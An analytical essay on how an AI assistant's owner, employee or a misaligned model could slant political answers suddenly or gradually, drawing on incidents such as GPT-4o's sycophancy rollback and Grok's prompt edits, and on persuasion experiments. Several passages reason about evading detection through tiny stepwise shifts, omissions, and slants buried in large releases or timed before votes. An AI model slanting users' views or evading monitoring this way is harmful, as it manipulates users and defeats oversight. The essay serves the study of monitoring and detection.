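# Sudden versus gradual slant as a way to steer the users of an AI assistant

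## What sudden and gradual slant are, and the argument that connects them

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and do tasks in ordinary language. Their answers come from a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People increasingly ask these programs political questions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39 percent of US voters said they were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

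Whoever controls an AI assistant could slant it to push users towards one side of a political question, either suddenly or gradually. One argument is that gradual slant is the one to worry about, because people notice a sudden slant and the company reverses it within days, while nobody notices a gradual one. This argument rests on several separate claims, some of which could be false even if the rest are true.

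### Slant and its size

Slant is a consistent tilt of an assistant's answers towards one side of a question, through wording, emphasis, selection or omission. An assistant with a slant against raising the estate tax, the tax on what a person leaves at death, might call it the "death tax", open with heirs who sell the family farm to pay the bill, and mention the revenue in the last line or not at all. Every statement in the answer could be true. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise says that bias can show up as one-sided framing or selective evidence even when the individual facts are correct.

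*What Drives Media Slant?*, by Gentzkow and Shapiro, measures the slant of newspapers by counting partisan phrases. It classes "death tax" as strongly Republican and "estate tax" as strongly Democratic, even though "estate tax" is the ordinary name. It compares newspapers with one another, so it needs no benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting. The same approach works for an assistant. We can tell that this month's answers lean further against the estate tax than last year's did without settling what a neutral answer would be. This only requires a reference to compare later versions with, either a fixed earlier version of the assistant or a record of its answers.

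Raters can measure the lean by scoring several hundred answers about the estate tax from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour). The scores will vary because the questions differ and the model words its answer differently each time. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual size of that variation, and it serves as the unit of lean. If the scores follow a bell curve, half of them start below the average. Tilting the answers against the tax by 0.6 SD puts about 73 percent of them below that original average, while a tilt of 0.05 SD puts 52 percent below it.

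A release is any change to what users receive, whether a new model, further training of an existing one, or an edit to its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message). Sudden slant introduces the whole intended tilt, here 0.6 SD, in one release. Gradual slant divides the same total into small steps in one direction over many releases, here twelve steps of 0.05 SD. Brief slant is a sudden slant that its maker intends to last only hours or days around a chosen moment, such as the eve of a vote on the tax.

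The steering actor is whoever slants the answers on purpose, most obviously the assistant's owner. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, imagine a provider that biases its model towards conservative Christian values, which might then affect its answers on abortion. An employee could also slant the answers behind the owner's back, or a government could pressure the company to do it. The essay *AI’s Political Architecture* describes such government pressure in the Trump administration's effort to require AI "free from ideological bias", a phrase the administration had not defined. The essay adds that, until better tools exist, technology executives decide the ideological direction of their models. The model itself could also be the steering actor if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

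### How a release reaches users, and what can tilt it

Most users of an assistant share a few models that run in the provider's data centres, so one change there alters the answers for all of them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week across all its products in September 2026. CTV News put the figure at 900 million in late February. A change can reach that many people quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that began to roll out on a Thursday and finished the next day, after a trial on a small number of users. It was one of five major updates to that model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

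A steering actor has three main levers: training data, post-training and the system prompt. Training data is the text from which the model first learns, and its makers choose what goes in. Post-training then adjusts the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's account, the model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The choice and weighting of signals shape the result, so a signal that scored answers against the estate tax slightly higher would, over many rounds, produce more of them. Anthropic also uses this stage to shape how its model handles politics, by training it on chosen character traits that include even-handedness. Another company could use the same method to make its model less even-handed. The system prompt is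 the easiest lever to use, since adding a sentence requires no retraining. It is also the one with a record of political use. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts how, in early 2025, an edit to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

Providers have smaller levers as well. Many assistants fetch documents from the web before they answer, and the provider can influence which ones. Metaxa and Engler add the user interface, such as how it displays an answer's sources. Outsiders see little of any of this. According to Metaxa and Engler, companies disclose changes to system prompts inconsistently, and further training can always happen without an announcement. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the update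 to be "fairly subtle".

### What slant is not

An assistant that gives the wrong threshold for the estate tax has made an error. Such errors fall on both sides of a question and need not favour anyone. If they always made the tax look harsher than it is, they would also be slant, whether or not anybody planned them.

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with whoever is talking to it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) traces it to post-training, where human raters tend to rank agreeable answers higher and the model generalises from that. A sycophantic model tells a supporter of the estate tax that the tax is fair and tells an opponent that it is theft, whereas slant would move both answers in the same direction. To separate the two, a tester has to vary who seems to be asking, but the paper notes that the developers' own evaluations tend to vary the wording of the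 question instead.

Personalisation also gives different people different answers, but based on settings or stored information about them. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and custom instructions, which in the company's view do not change the facts. The essay *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* goes further and proposes a menu of ideological lenses, so that users declare their politics instead of the model guessing them. A reader who picks a conservative lens and gets a conservative answer on the estate tax has received what they asked for. Personalisation becomes hard to tell from sycophancy once memory features infer a user's politics from old conversations, because the provider is then tailoring answers to a guess.

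Natural drift is unintended movement in a model's answers between releases. A company might retrain its model to write better code and find that its answers on taxes have moved too. Natural drift resembles gradual slant more than anything else on this list does, because a small unintended step looks the same as a small deliberate one. The two differ in their direction over time. Twelve deliberate steps of 0.05 SD in the same direction would move the answers 0.6 SD. If each step were instead random, for or against the tax, many would cancel, and the answers would typically end up about 0.17 SD from where they began, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

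### The five premises

The argument that gradual slant is the real danger runs as follows.

1. People notice a large sudden slant fast.
2. Notice ends that slant before it does much.
3. Small steps escape notice, by people and by tests.
4. The effects of small covert slant add up.
5. Someone can hold one direction over many releases.

It follows that sudden slant limits itself, and that gradual slant, or drift, is the greater danger and the kind a careful actor trying to steer users would choose.

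Kröger and Barkett already make part of this argument. They say chatbots should be monitored, even though users could probably recognise drastic changes on their own, because shifts in framing or emphasis too subtle for people to recognise can still affect judgement. They add that a person who does see a difference cannot easily tell a real change from the model's ordinary randomness. These points cover premises 1 and 3 and touch on 4. Kröger and Barkett do not argue that noticing a change leads to its reversal, or that anybody could keep up a campaign of small steps.

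Premise 1 applies more to crowds than to individuals. One user sees a few answers on the estate tax and has no old ones to compare them with, and 27 percent of the answers after the sudden change would still score above the old average. But with hundreds of millions of users, only a few need to compare answers to notice the change.

Premise 2 requires more than people noticing the slant. The company must also withdraw it, or users must learn to discount what the assistant tells them. The company has good reason to withdraw a slant introduced by a rogue employee, but if the owner is behind it, someone has to make the owner act, through bad press, lost customers or a regulator. The premise also requires that the slant had little effect in the days before it ended.

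Premise 3 covers both people and tests, but tests can use different baselines. A test that compares each release with the one before it has to detect a shift of 0.05 SD every time. A test that compares each release with a fixed reference version has to detect 0.05 SD in the first month, 0.3 by the sixth and 0.6 by the twelfth, so gradual slant has to go undetected at 0.6 SD as well as at 0.05 to escape it. This second test is possible only if somebody saved the old answers. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers cannot find out what a model would have answered last year to a question that nobody asked it then.

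Premise 4 links slanted answers to changes in users' beliefs. For effects to add up, what a user absorbs in March must persist until June, when the slant is slightly stronger. Effects might also build as people influence each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this mathematically, with an AI system that sits between the members of a social network and alters the opinions they express and perceive. In a simple version, each person's opinion is a weighted average, with weight 0.2 on their original view and 0.8 on what their neighbours seem to think, and the system adds a small amount *b* to every opinion people read. Everyone shifts by 0.8*b* in the first round. Those shifted opinions feed into later rounds until the total shift settles at 0.8*b*/(1 − 0.8), or four times *b*. The multiplier depends on how much weight people give their neighbours. At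 a weight of 0.3, it falls to about 0.4, so the total shift is smaller than *b*.

Premise 5 requires control as well as patience. The steering actor must be able to produce a dozen steps of about 0.05 SD in the intended direction, while the company replaces models and changes training methods for unrelated reasons. Kröger and Barkett call it an open question whether anyone can reliably guide a model towards a coherent ideological stance.

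### Which conclusion needs which premises

The claim that sudden slant limits itself depends only on premises 1 and 2, so it would hold even if gradual slant were impossible.

The claim that drift is the greater danger needs all five, because it compares drift with sudden slant. The two can be compared by exposure, which is the size of a slant multiplied by how long users receive it. The table gives the exposure over the first year, assuming monthly releases and 30-day months.

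| Tilt | What happens to it | Exposure (SD-months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 SD in one release | Company reverses it after 3 days | 0.06 |
| 0.6 SD in one release | Stays all year | 7.2 |
| 0.05 SD more each month | Company reverses it after 4 months | 0.5 |
| 0.05 SD more each month | Continues all year | 3.9 |

If premises 1 and 2 hold, gradual slant delivers 65 times as much exposure as sudden slant. If either premise fails and the sudden slant stays in place, the sudden slant delivers nearly twice as much exposure as the gradual one, because it runs at full strength from the first day. The two deliver equal exposure if the sudden slant lasts six and a half months, so a steering actor who expects it to last longer has no reason, on exposure alone, to use small steps.

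The gradual side of the argument depends on the other three premises. If premise 3 is false, somebody catches the campaign early and total exposure stays small, although even a four-month campaign delivers about eight times the exposure of a three-day sudden slant. If premise 4 is false, users receive 3.9 SD-months of slant but their beliefs don't change. If premise 5 is false, the steps stop or don't keep a consistent direction, and the slant of the answers never reaches 0.6.

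An argument with five premises is weaker than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would put 64 percent on the first two together and 33 percent on all five. The premises are not independent, however, because observant users and good tests make premise 1 more likely and premise 3 less likely. The argument therefore works only if the threshold of notice falls between 0.05 and 0.6 SD.

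### Harder to detect and more harmful

Premise 3 is that gradual slant is harder to detect, meaning that people are less likely to notice it. It doesn't follow that gradual slant is more harmful, because harm depends on how the slant affects people's beliefs and choices. A slant of 0.001 SD would be harder to detect than anything in the table, but it would presumably change nothing. Being hard to detect makes a slant more harmful only by letting it last longer and keeping users from discounting it.

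Exposure can also understate the effect of a slant, because it counts every day equally, while a vote on the estate tax happens on one day. A steering actor who slants the answers for the 48 hours before the polls close produces 0.04 SD-months of exposure, less than the gradual campaign produces in its first month. The whole country may know about the slant by the following morning, but the votes will already have been cast.

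## How quickly sudden changes in chatbots have been noticed

The claim that people quickly notice a large, sudden slant rests mostly on a few public incidents in which users, journalists or staff saw that a popular chatbot had begun to behave differently. Companies have published times for several of these incidents, so we can count the hours or days between the change and its discovery.

### A flattering ChatGPT, April 2025

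OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The two-day rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company needed about three days to recognise the problem and five to remove it completely. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

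The update had passed OpenAI's checks before launch. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. Those users seemed to like it, but people tend to like flattery, so the test was a poor way to catch it. The training had probably made matters worse, because OpenAI had added a reward signal built on the same kind of clicks, so the test partly scored the model on something it had learned to produce. OpenAI had also tried out several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.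 It now thinks the combination made the model sycophantic.

Some of the staff who chat with each new model before launch said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their hunch against favourable numbers, went with the numbers, and later called that the wrong decision.

A slanted model would probably pass an A/B test too. Someone who asks once about the estate tax and gets a mildly hostile answer has little reason to click thumbs-down, and an opponent of the tax may click thumbs-up. Detection also depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 posts a complaint each week that other people recognise and repeat. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing such a complaint in a week, while 500 million users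 would produce 5,000. A change can therefore go unnoticed in a trial and become a scandal within three days of launch.

### Grok, 2025

Anyone on the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. In May 2025 many of those replies turned to "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question had been. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say there when it discovered or removed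 the change. Platformer reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of them, but that xAI took more than a day to explain. In the meantime, users and journalists, including Aric Toler of the *New York Times*, had been sharing screenshots.

xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock and catch what its automated systems missed.

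Less than two months later Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. This time xAI published a fuller timeline, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A code update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and staff saw "undesired responses" the next morning. xAI disabled the account after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Engineers then removed or altered parts of the system to find the cause. They blamed a few old instructions that the update had brought back. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

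xAI gave the public credit for the discovery. Its statement on the evening of 8 July, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes, said that "thanks to the millions of users on X" the company could quickly find where training needed improvement. In a later letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs said that the company evaluates every update extensively beforehand. She also said that the underlying model had not changed at all, because the fault lay in the code that connects it to X. If so, an evaluation of the model alone could not have found it.

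The 16-hour figure is uncertain because xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt a little earlier. PolitiFact places that edit over the 4 July weekend, while *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) places it on Monday 7 July. In the new lines, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. By the morning of 8 July, users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right. One reported that Grok had said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" because their policies raise taxes and expand dependency on government.

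Of these incidents, this rightward shift comes closest to a sudden slant on policy, and people noticed it within one to four days. The shift was not subtle, though, since the answer openly took a party's side. Users also had unusual help, because Musk had announced on 4 July that they should notice a difference in Grok's answers, and Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, could read the new instructions and point to them as the explanation.

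### America.gov and other cases from 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from official sources and runs on Grok and Google's Gemini. It soon contradicted the president, saying, for example, that no widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked about the election again, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". Reporters had noticed the change within hours at most.

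The cause of the change was much harder to establish. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, followed a question about grocery prices through the first day. The chatbot answered it in the morning with official data that contradicted Trump, refused it in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by the evening. According to Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, the chatbot refused the next morning to tell Lotz who won the 2020 election, although a colleague in Arkansas got a straight answer. Lotz was getting answers again by late afternoon. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot kept rejecting Trump's claim about record inflation that day but declined to discuss past elections.

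Lotz asked experts what might explain this. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested several innocent explanations. The questions might sit on the boundary of what the model treats as too political, so its response varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle them differently, or the site might be serving stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that it could be chance but said the restrictions might also be "shaping the output" to suit the president. In its statement, the White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. People noticed the change very quickly but could not show that anyone had made it on purpose.

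A fault in Grok the previous month was easier to recognise because its answers made no sense. According to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), users were reporting the problem while xAI maintained that its services were operational.

### What made these changes easy to see

A single one of Grok's May 2025 replies was enough to show that something was wrong, because even somebody who had never used Grok would have found it odd to ask about baseball and read about South African farmers. The same is true of a chatbot that praises Hitler. The replies were also public, so one person's discovery could reach everyone else on X within minutes. ChatGPT's conversations are private, which may be partly why OpenAI took three days to respond to a change that reached far more people. ChatGPT's flattery was also less obvious, and some users enjoyed it.

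Access to the instructions helped people notice some changes. The February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt, which concerned Musk, Trump and misinformation, only made Grok leave information out, which is usually hard to notice. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* recounts that X users spotted the problem and that Grok's replies described its instruction to ignore sources saying that the two men spread misinformation. The published prompt helped less with the antisemitic posts of July, since xAI said the lines responsible came in through other code. If a company introduces a slant through post-training, users have no written instruction to find. OpenAI needed a statistical comparison of training outputs to find out why its own models had picked up a verbal habit.

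All these changes were sudden and most were also conspicuous, so it is hard to say which property got them noticed. I think the changes behind the two Grok scandals were noticed almost entirely because they were conspicuous. If xAI had introduced the South Africa line gradually over ten releases, people would presumably have noticed once the replies became strange enough, and the change would have ended the same way.

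By contrast, reporters noticed the change at America.gov because they had the chatbot's earlier answer from that same morning. A government website that declines to discuss elections is not strange in itself, and if the chatbot had refused from the start, there might have been no story. GPT-4o probably falls somewhere in between, since regular users knew how ChatGPT used to talk to them, but some of its praise would have seemed excessive even to a newcomer.

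The cause of a sudden change is also easier to find. The company can look at what it released that day and put the old version back, as OpenAI did. Someone trying to steer users could make the cause harder to find by hiding a slant among many other changes in a large release.

### Changes that nobody caught

Every known case is one that somebody caught, so the record shows how long detection took in those cases but not how often sudden changes are detected. Suppose that companies made five large sudden slants in two years, all of them crude, and that the public caught all five within three days. If companies had instead made a hundred, five crude and ninety-five mild, and the public had caught only the crude ones, the newspapers would have carried the same five stories, but the share detected would have been 5 percent instead of 100 percent.

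The record is also biased toward fast detection, because it leaves out slants that haven't been found yet. If half of all slants were found within a week and the other half after three years, a two-year record would contain only the first half, and a reader would wrongly conclude that every slant is found within a week. Most of the incidents here date from 2025 or 2026, so slants that take years to find would mostly be missing.

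Nobody outside the companies knows how many changes there were. One of GPT-4o's five major updates ended in a public rollback, but that doesn't show whether the other four had hidden faults. System prompts change more often than models do. Platformer mentions that Drew Breunig reviewed the 17,000-word prompt for Anthropic's Claude and found many small insertions, which he called "hotfixes", meant to correct problems found after release. Most are surely harmless, like the one that told Claude to recognise Trump as president although its training data ended before he took office. But they show that unannounced edits are routine, and an edit that slanted answers on the estate tax would be one among many.

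There is some evidence that people missed other changes, or at least did not measure them at the time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper later found shifts on a range of policy questions by running Grok under its old prompts. The May 2025 edit may also have had a quieter effect. Around that time Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and xAI eventually attributed that reply to the same edit. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) came out, xAI had explained the South Africa replies but had not yet said whether the two were connected. If xAI is right about the cause, the edit had one effect that was widely noticed within hours and another that drew less attention, which people found while they were already watching Grok closely.

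Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate catches, and the same method could estimate how many slants are missed. Suppose users catch six slants in a year, an auditor working separately catches ten, and three are on both lists. The users found 30 percent of the auditor's cases. If they also found 30 percent of all slants, there were twenty in total, and seven were missed by both. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but both would contain the crude cases, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The calculation can't be done for the incidents of 2025 and 2026, because they make up a single list, mostly from users and journalists.

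A provider could get a better answer by planting slants of known size and counting how many of them users report. This would mean misleading some of its users, unless it recruited volunteers who agreed to use an assistant that might be slanted. Volunteers on the lookout would probably notice more than ordinary users, so the result would be an upper limit on what ordinary users notice.

So far, the incidents support a narrower claim than premise 1. When a chatbot with millions of users suddenly becomes absurd, offensive or openly partisan, people notice within hours or a few days. I would be surprised to see a counterexample. But someone who wants to change users' minds about a tax has no reason to make the assistant absurd.

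### A sudden but mild slant

If the estate-tax slant of 0.6 SD were introduced overnight, users who asked about baseball would not hear about the tax. Users who asked about the tax would still get fluent, accurate answers, but those answers would open with the family farm more often and mention the revenue less often. If a suspicious user posted a screenshot, it would show an answer that the old version could easily have given.

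Under the bell curve, one answer is only weak evidence of the change. An answer that scores one SD below the old average is only about 1.5 times as likely after the change as before. Even an answer two SDs below, which most people would consider a polemic against the tax, is only 2.8 times as likely. By contrast, xAI's edit probably made a reply about white genocide to a question about baseball thousands of times as likely, so one screenshot was enough to detect the change.

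A crowd is more likely than a single user to notice a sudden slant, because a shift in the average answer makes extreme answers much more common. The old version gave an answer more than two SDs below its average about once in 44 tries, and the slanted version gives one that low about once in 12. Over millions of conversations that means more than three times as many polemics, and some people would complain. But people already complained about the old version's worst answers, and they post individual answers, not the share that annoyed them. An observer would therefore have to see complaints rise above their usual level, which would be harder if news about the tax had led more people to ask about it that week.

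The closest documented case of a sudden, mild change is an increase in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 percent more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The increase did not look alarming, and the habit remained. It became hard to miss only with later models, and OpenAI then traced it to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI retired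 the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count.

Users noticed within weeks that GPT-5.1 was different, but they described the change as one of manner. The increase in goblins turned up in the data because one employee happened to suggest searching for the word, and no one acted on it even though goblins appeared nearly three times as often as usual. Political slant might be easier to catch, since people care more about taxes and a company would be embarrassed to find a sharp rise in the phrase "death tax". But someone would still have to think of searching for the phrase, and a slant that works by leaving out what the tax pays for adds no word to search for.

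## Whether being noticed limits the effect of a sudden slant

Noticing a sudden slant doesn't automatically limit its effect, but it may lead the provider to reverse the slant, or users to discount what the assistant tells them or stop using it. Premise 2 holds only if at least one of these happens soon enough, and affects enough people, to matter. Providers reversed the slant in several real incidents, and researchers have measured discounting in randomised experiments. There is little evidence on users leaving beyond a few usage figures.

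### Who wants the slant gone

In the best-documented incidents of 2025, the companies wanted to undo the change as much as the public did. OpenAI had not meant to make ChatGPT flatter people, and xAI described Grok's extreme posts as the result of accidents or unauthorised edits, so neither company lost anything it valued by reversing the change.

If an employee slipped a slant into the system prompt, the provider could also undo it by deleting a sentence. A slant that came from a misaligned model would be harder to remove, because the previous version might have the same aims and just pursue them less openly. The provider would have to work out how far back the misalignment went before it knew which version to restore.

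An owner who ordered the slant will end it only if its drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits, which depends on the owner's politics and finances as well as on the public. Grok is the assistant for which outsiders have best measured what the owner did after a slant was noticed.

### The New York Times test of Grok

In the summer of 2025 the *New York Times* repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The reporters used Grok's API, which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. They recreated older versions of the chatbot by loading the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, then compared the versions' answers.

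By 11 July, The Decoder reports, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. On about a third, most of them about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers had moved to the left, according to the passage of the article that FlowingData quotes. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". Under the early July prompt, which allowed "politically incorrect" answers, it said the data pointed to the left.

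The heise online article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes a rightward trend in Grok's answers from May onwards, with one interruption. Just after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July, an update shifted the answers markedly to the left, and xAI reversed it days later. On 8 July Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff". On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again permitted politically incorrect answers.

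The scandal made xAI withdraw Grok's rightward slant, but only for a few days. The public outcry got Grok to stop praising Hitler, but it did not make the owner give up the politics he wanted from the chatbot.

Complaints also led to slant. Musk promised to change Grok's answer on political violence after a user of X complained that Grok was too progressive. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a correction. *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (eWeek, 2025) recounts that by the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates, a favourite theme of Musk's. Here an owner slanted the answers to suit some of the users who complained, whereas Premise 2 treats public attention as a limit on slant.

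The test counts how many answers moved in each direction, not how far they moved, so its result can't be converted into the SD used for the estate-tax example. Swapping prompts also shows only the effect of the prompts. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, in the same month, and said the instructions behind the antisemitic posts had come in through other code. The prompts clearly mattered, though, since a version of Grok for businesses that ran without them gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. Nobody measured whether any of this changed what Grok's users believed.

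### Grok since July 2025

Later measurements of Grok differ. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* says that adjustments after July brought it closer to neutral again. According to *AI’s Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers involved, Americans who were shown answers from the major models available by late summer 2025 rated Grok the most left-wing. That result is compatible with the *Times* test if the raters saw answers from the model without the prompt that xAI adds on X. In mid-2026 the *Washington Post* tested several chatbots on political questions, and Grok gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

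A test in October 2026 suggested the opposite. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the coming midterm elections and demanded one name. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts for the main sample of 479 races, with three attempts at each. Grok chose the Republican in 952 of its 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate (92 percent), and GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97 percent). These percentages exclude refusals, which numbered 375 for Grok and 313 for GPT.

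Much of Grok's lean seems to have come from its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that these included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. When the researchers switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That test changed two things at once, so it can't prove that search was responsible. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), the researchers also saw extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests. If so, anyone who relies on the company's published prompts would miss part of what shapes the answers.

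As OpenAI pointed out in its reply, most people never use the API, and the consumer apps refused the same question. Parikh said that simple prompts still got the apps to give recommendations, which largely matched the earlier ones, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. Parikh was more concerned about indirect questions, such as which issues should matter most to a voter, because the answers could show a lean even if nobody asked for a name.

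These tests used different questions, versions and channels, so they can't show whether the slant of July 2025 lasted. They do rule out the simple account that a chatbot returns to its earlier position once the public notices its owner's slant. More than a year after the scandal and the newspaper's analysis, the public still could not say with confidence which way Grok leaned, and Musk's company was still free to change it.

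### Users who discount what they read

If the owner keeps the slant, users can still protect themselves by trusting the assistant less. Three teams have tested this by telling people something about a chatbot just before it tried to persuade them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 adults in the UK in July 2026. Each rated their attitude on one of 60 policy issues from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot that argued for one side, and rated it again. The bot had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group received no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the last saw the label plus the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with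 the label and instructions. The label alone probably failed to reduce the effect because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had three rounds to change their minds and had to stay truthful. Beforehand, some people read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read this and facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale among people who had read nothing, and by 0.86 among those who had read about Altman. In the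 first group, 34 percent abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22 percent in the second.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies of a warning that names no company or party. The warning says that language models can have motives of their own, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. The 3,208 American participants then talked about housing with GPT-4.1, or about one of fifteen political topics with Grok 4.5.

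| Experiment | What people read before the chat | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | "AI-generated" label | None worth noticing |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Label plus the bot's aim and instructions | Cut by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems may be biased despite efforts at balance | None detectable |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | Cut by 23 percent |
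| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus Altman's political ties | Cut by 28 percent |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade and to select facts | Cut by 46 percent |

People do not seem to discount what an AI says much when they learn only that it is a machine or that machines are imperfect. They do discount it when they have reason to suspect that it is trying to influence them or is on the other side. Orchinik and Rand also told some people which way the bot would argue, and this made no significant difference. Users who hear that somebody has slanted an assistant may therefore become more careful without knowing the direction of the slant, although the comparison was too small to rule out a modest benefit from knowing it.

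In both the British experiment and the one on perceived bias, the people who discounted the message argued back more. Arguing back takes some effort and knowledge of the subject, so a person who asks about the estate tax because they know nothing about it is less able to do it. But DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for a difference according to how much people said they knew, and didn't find one.

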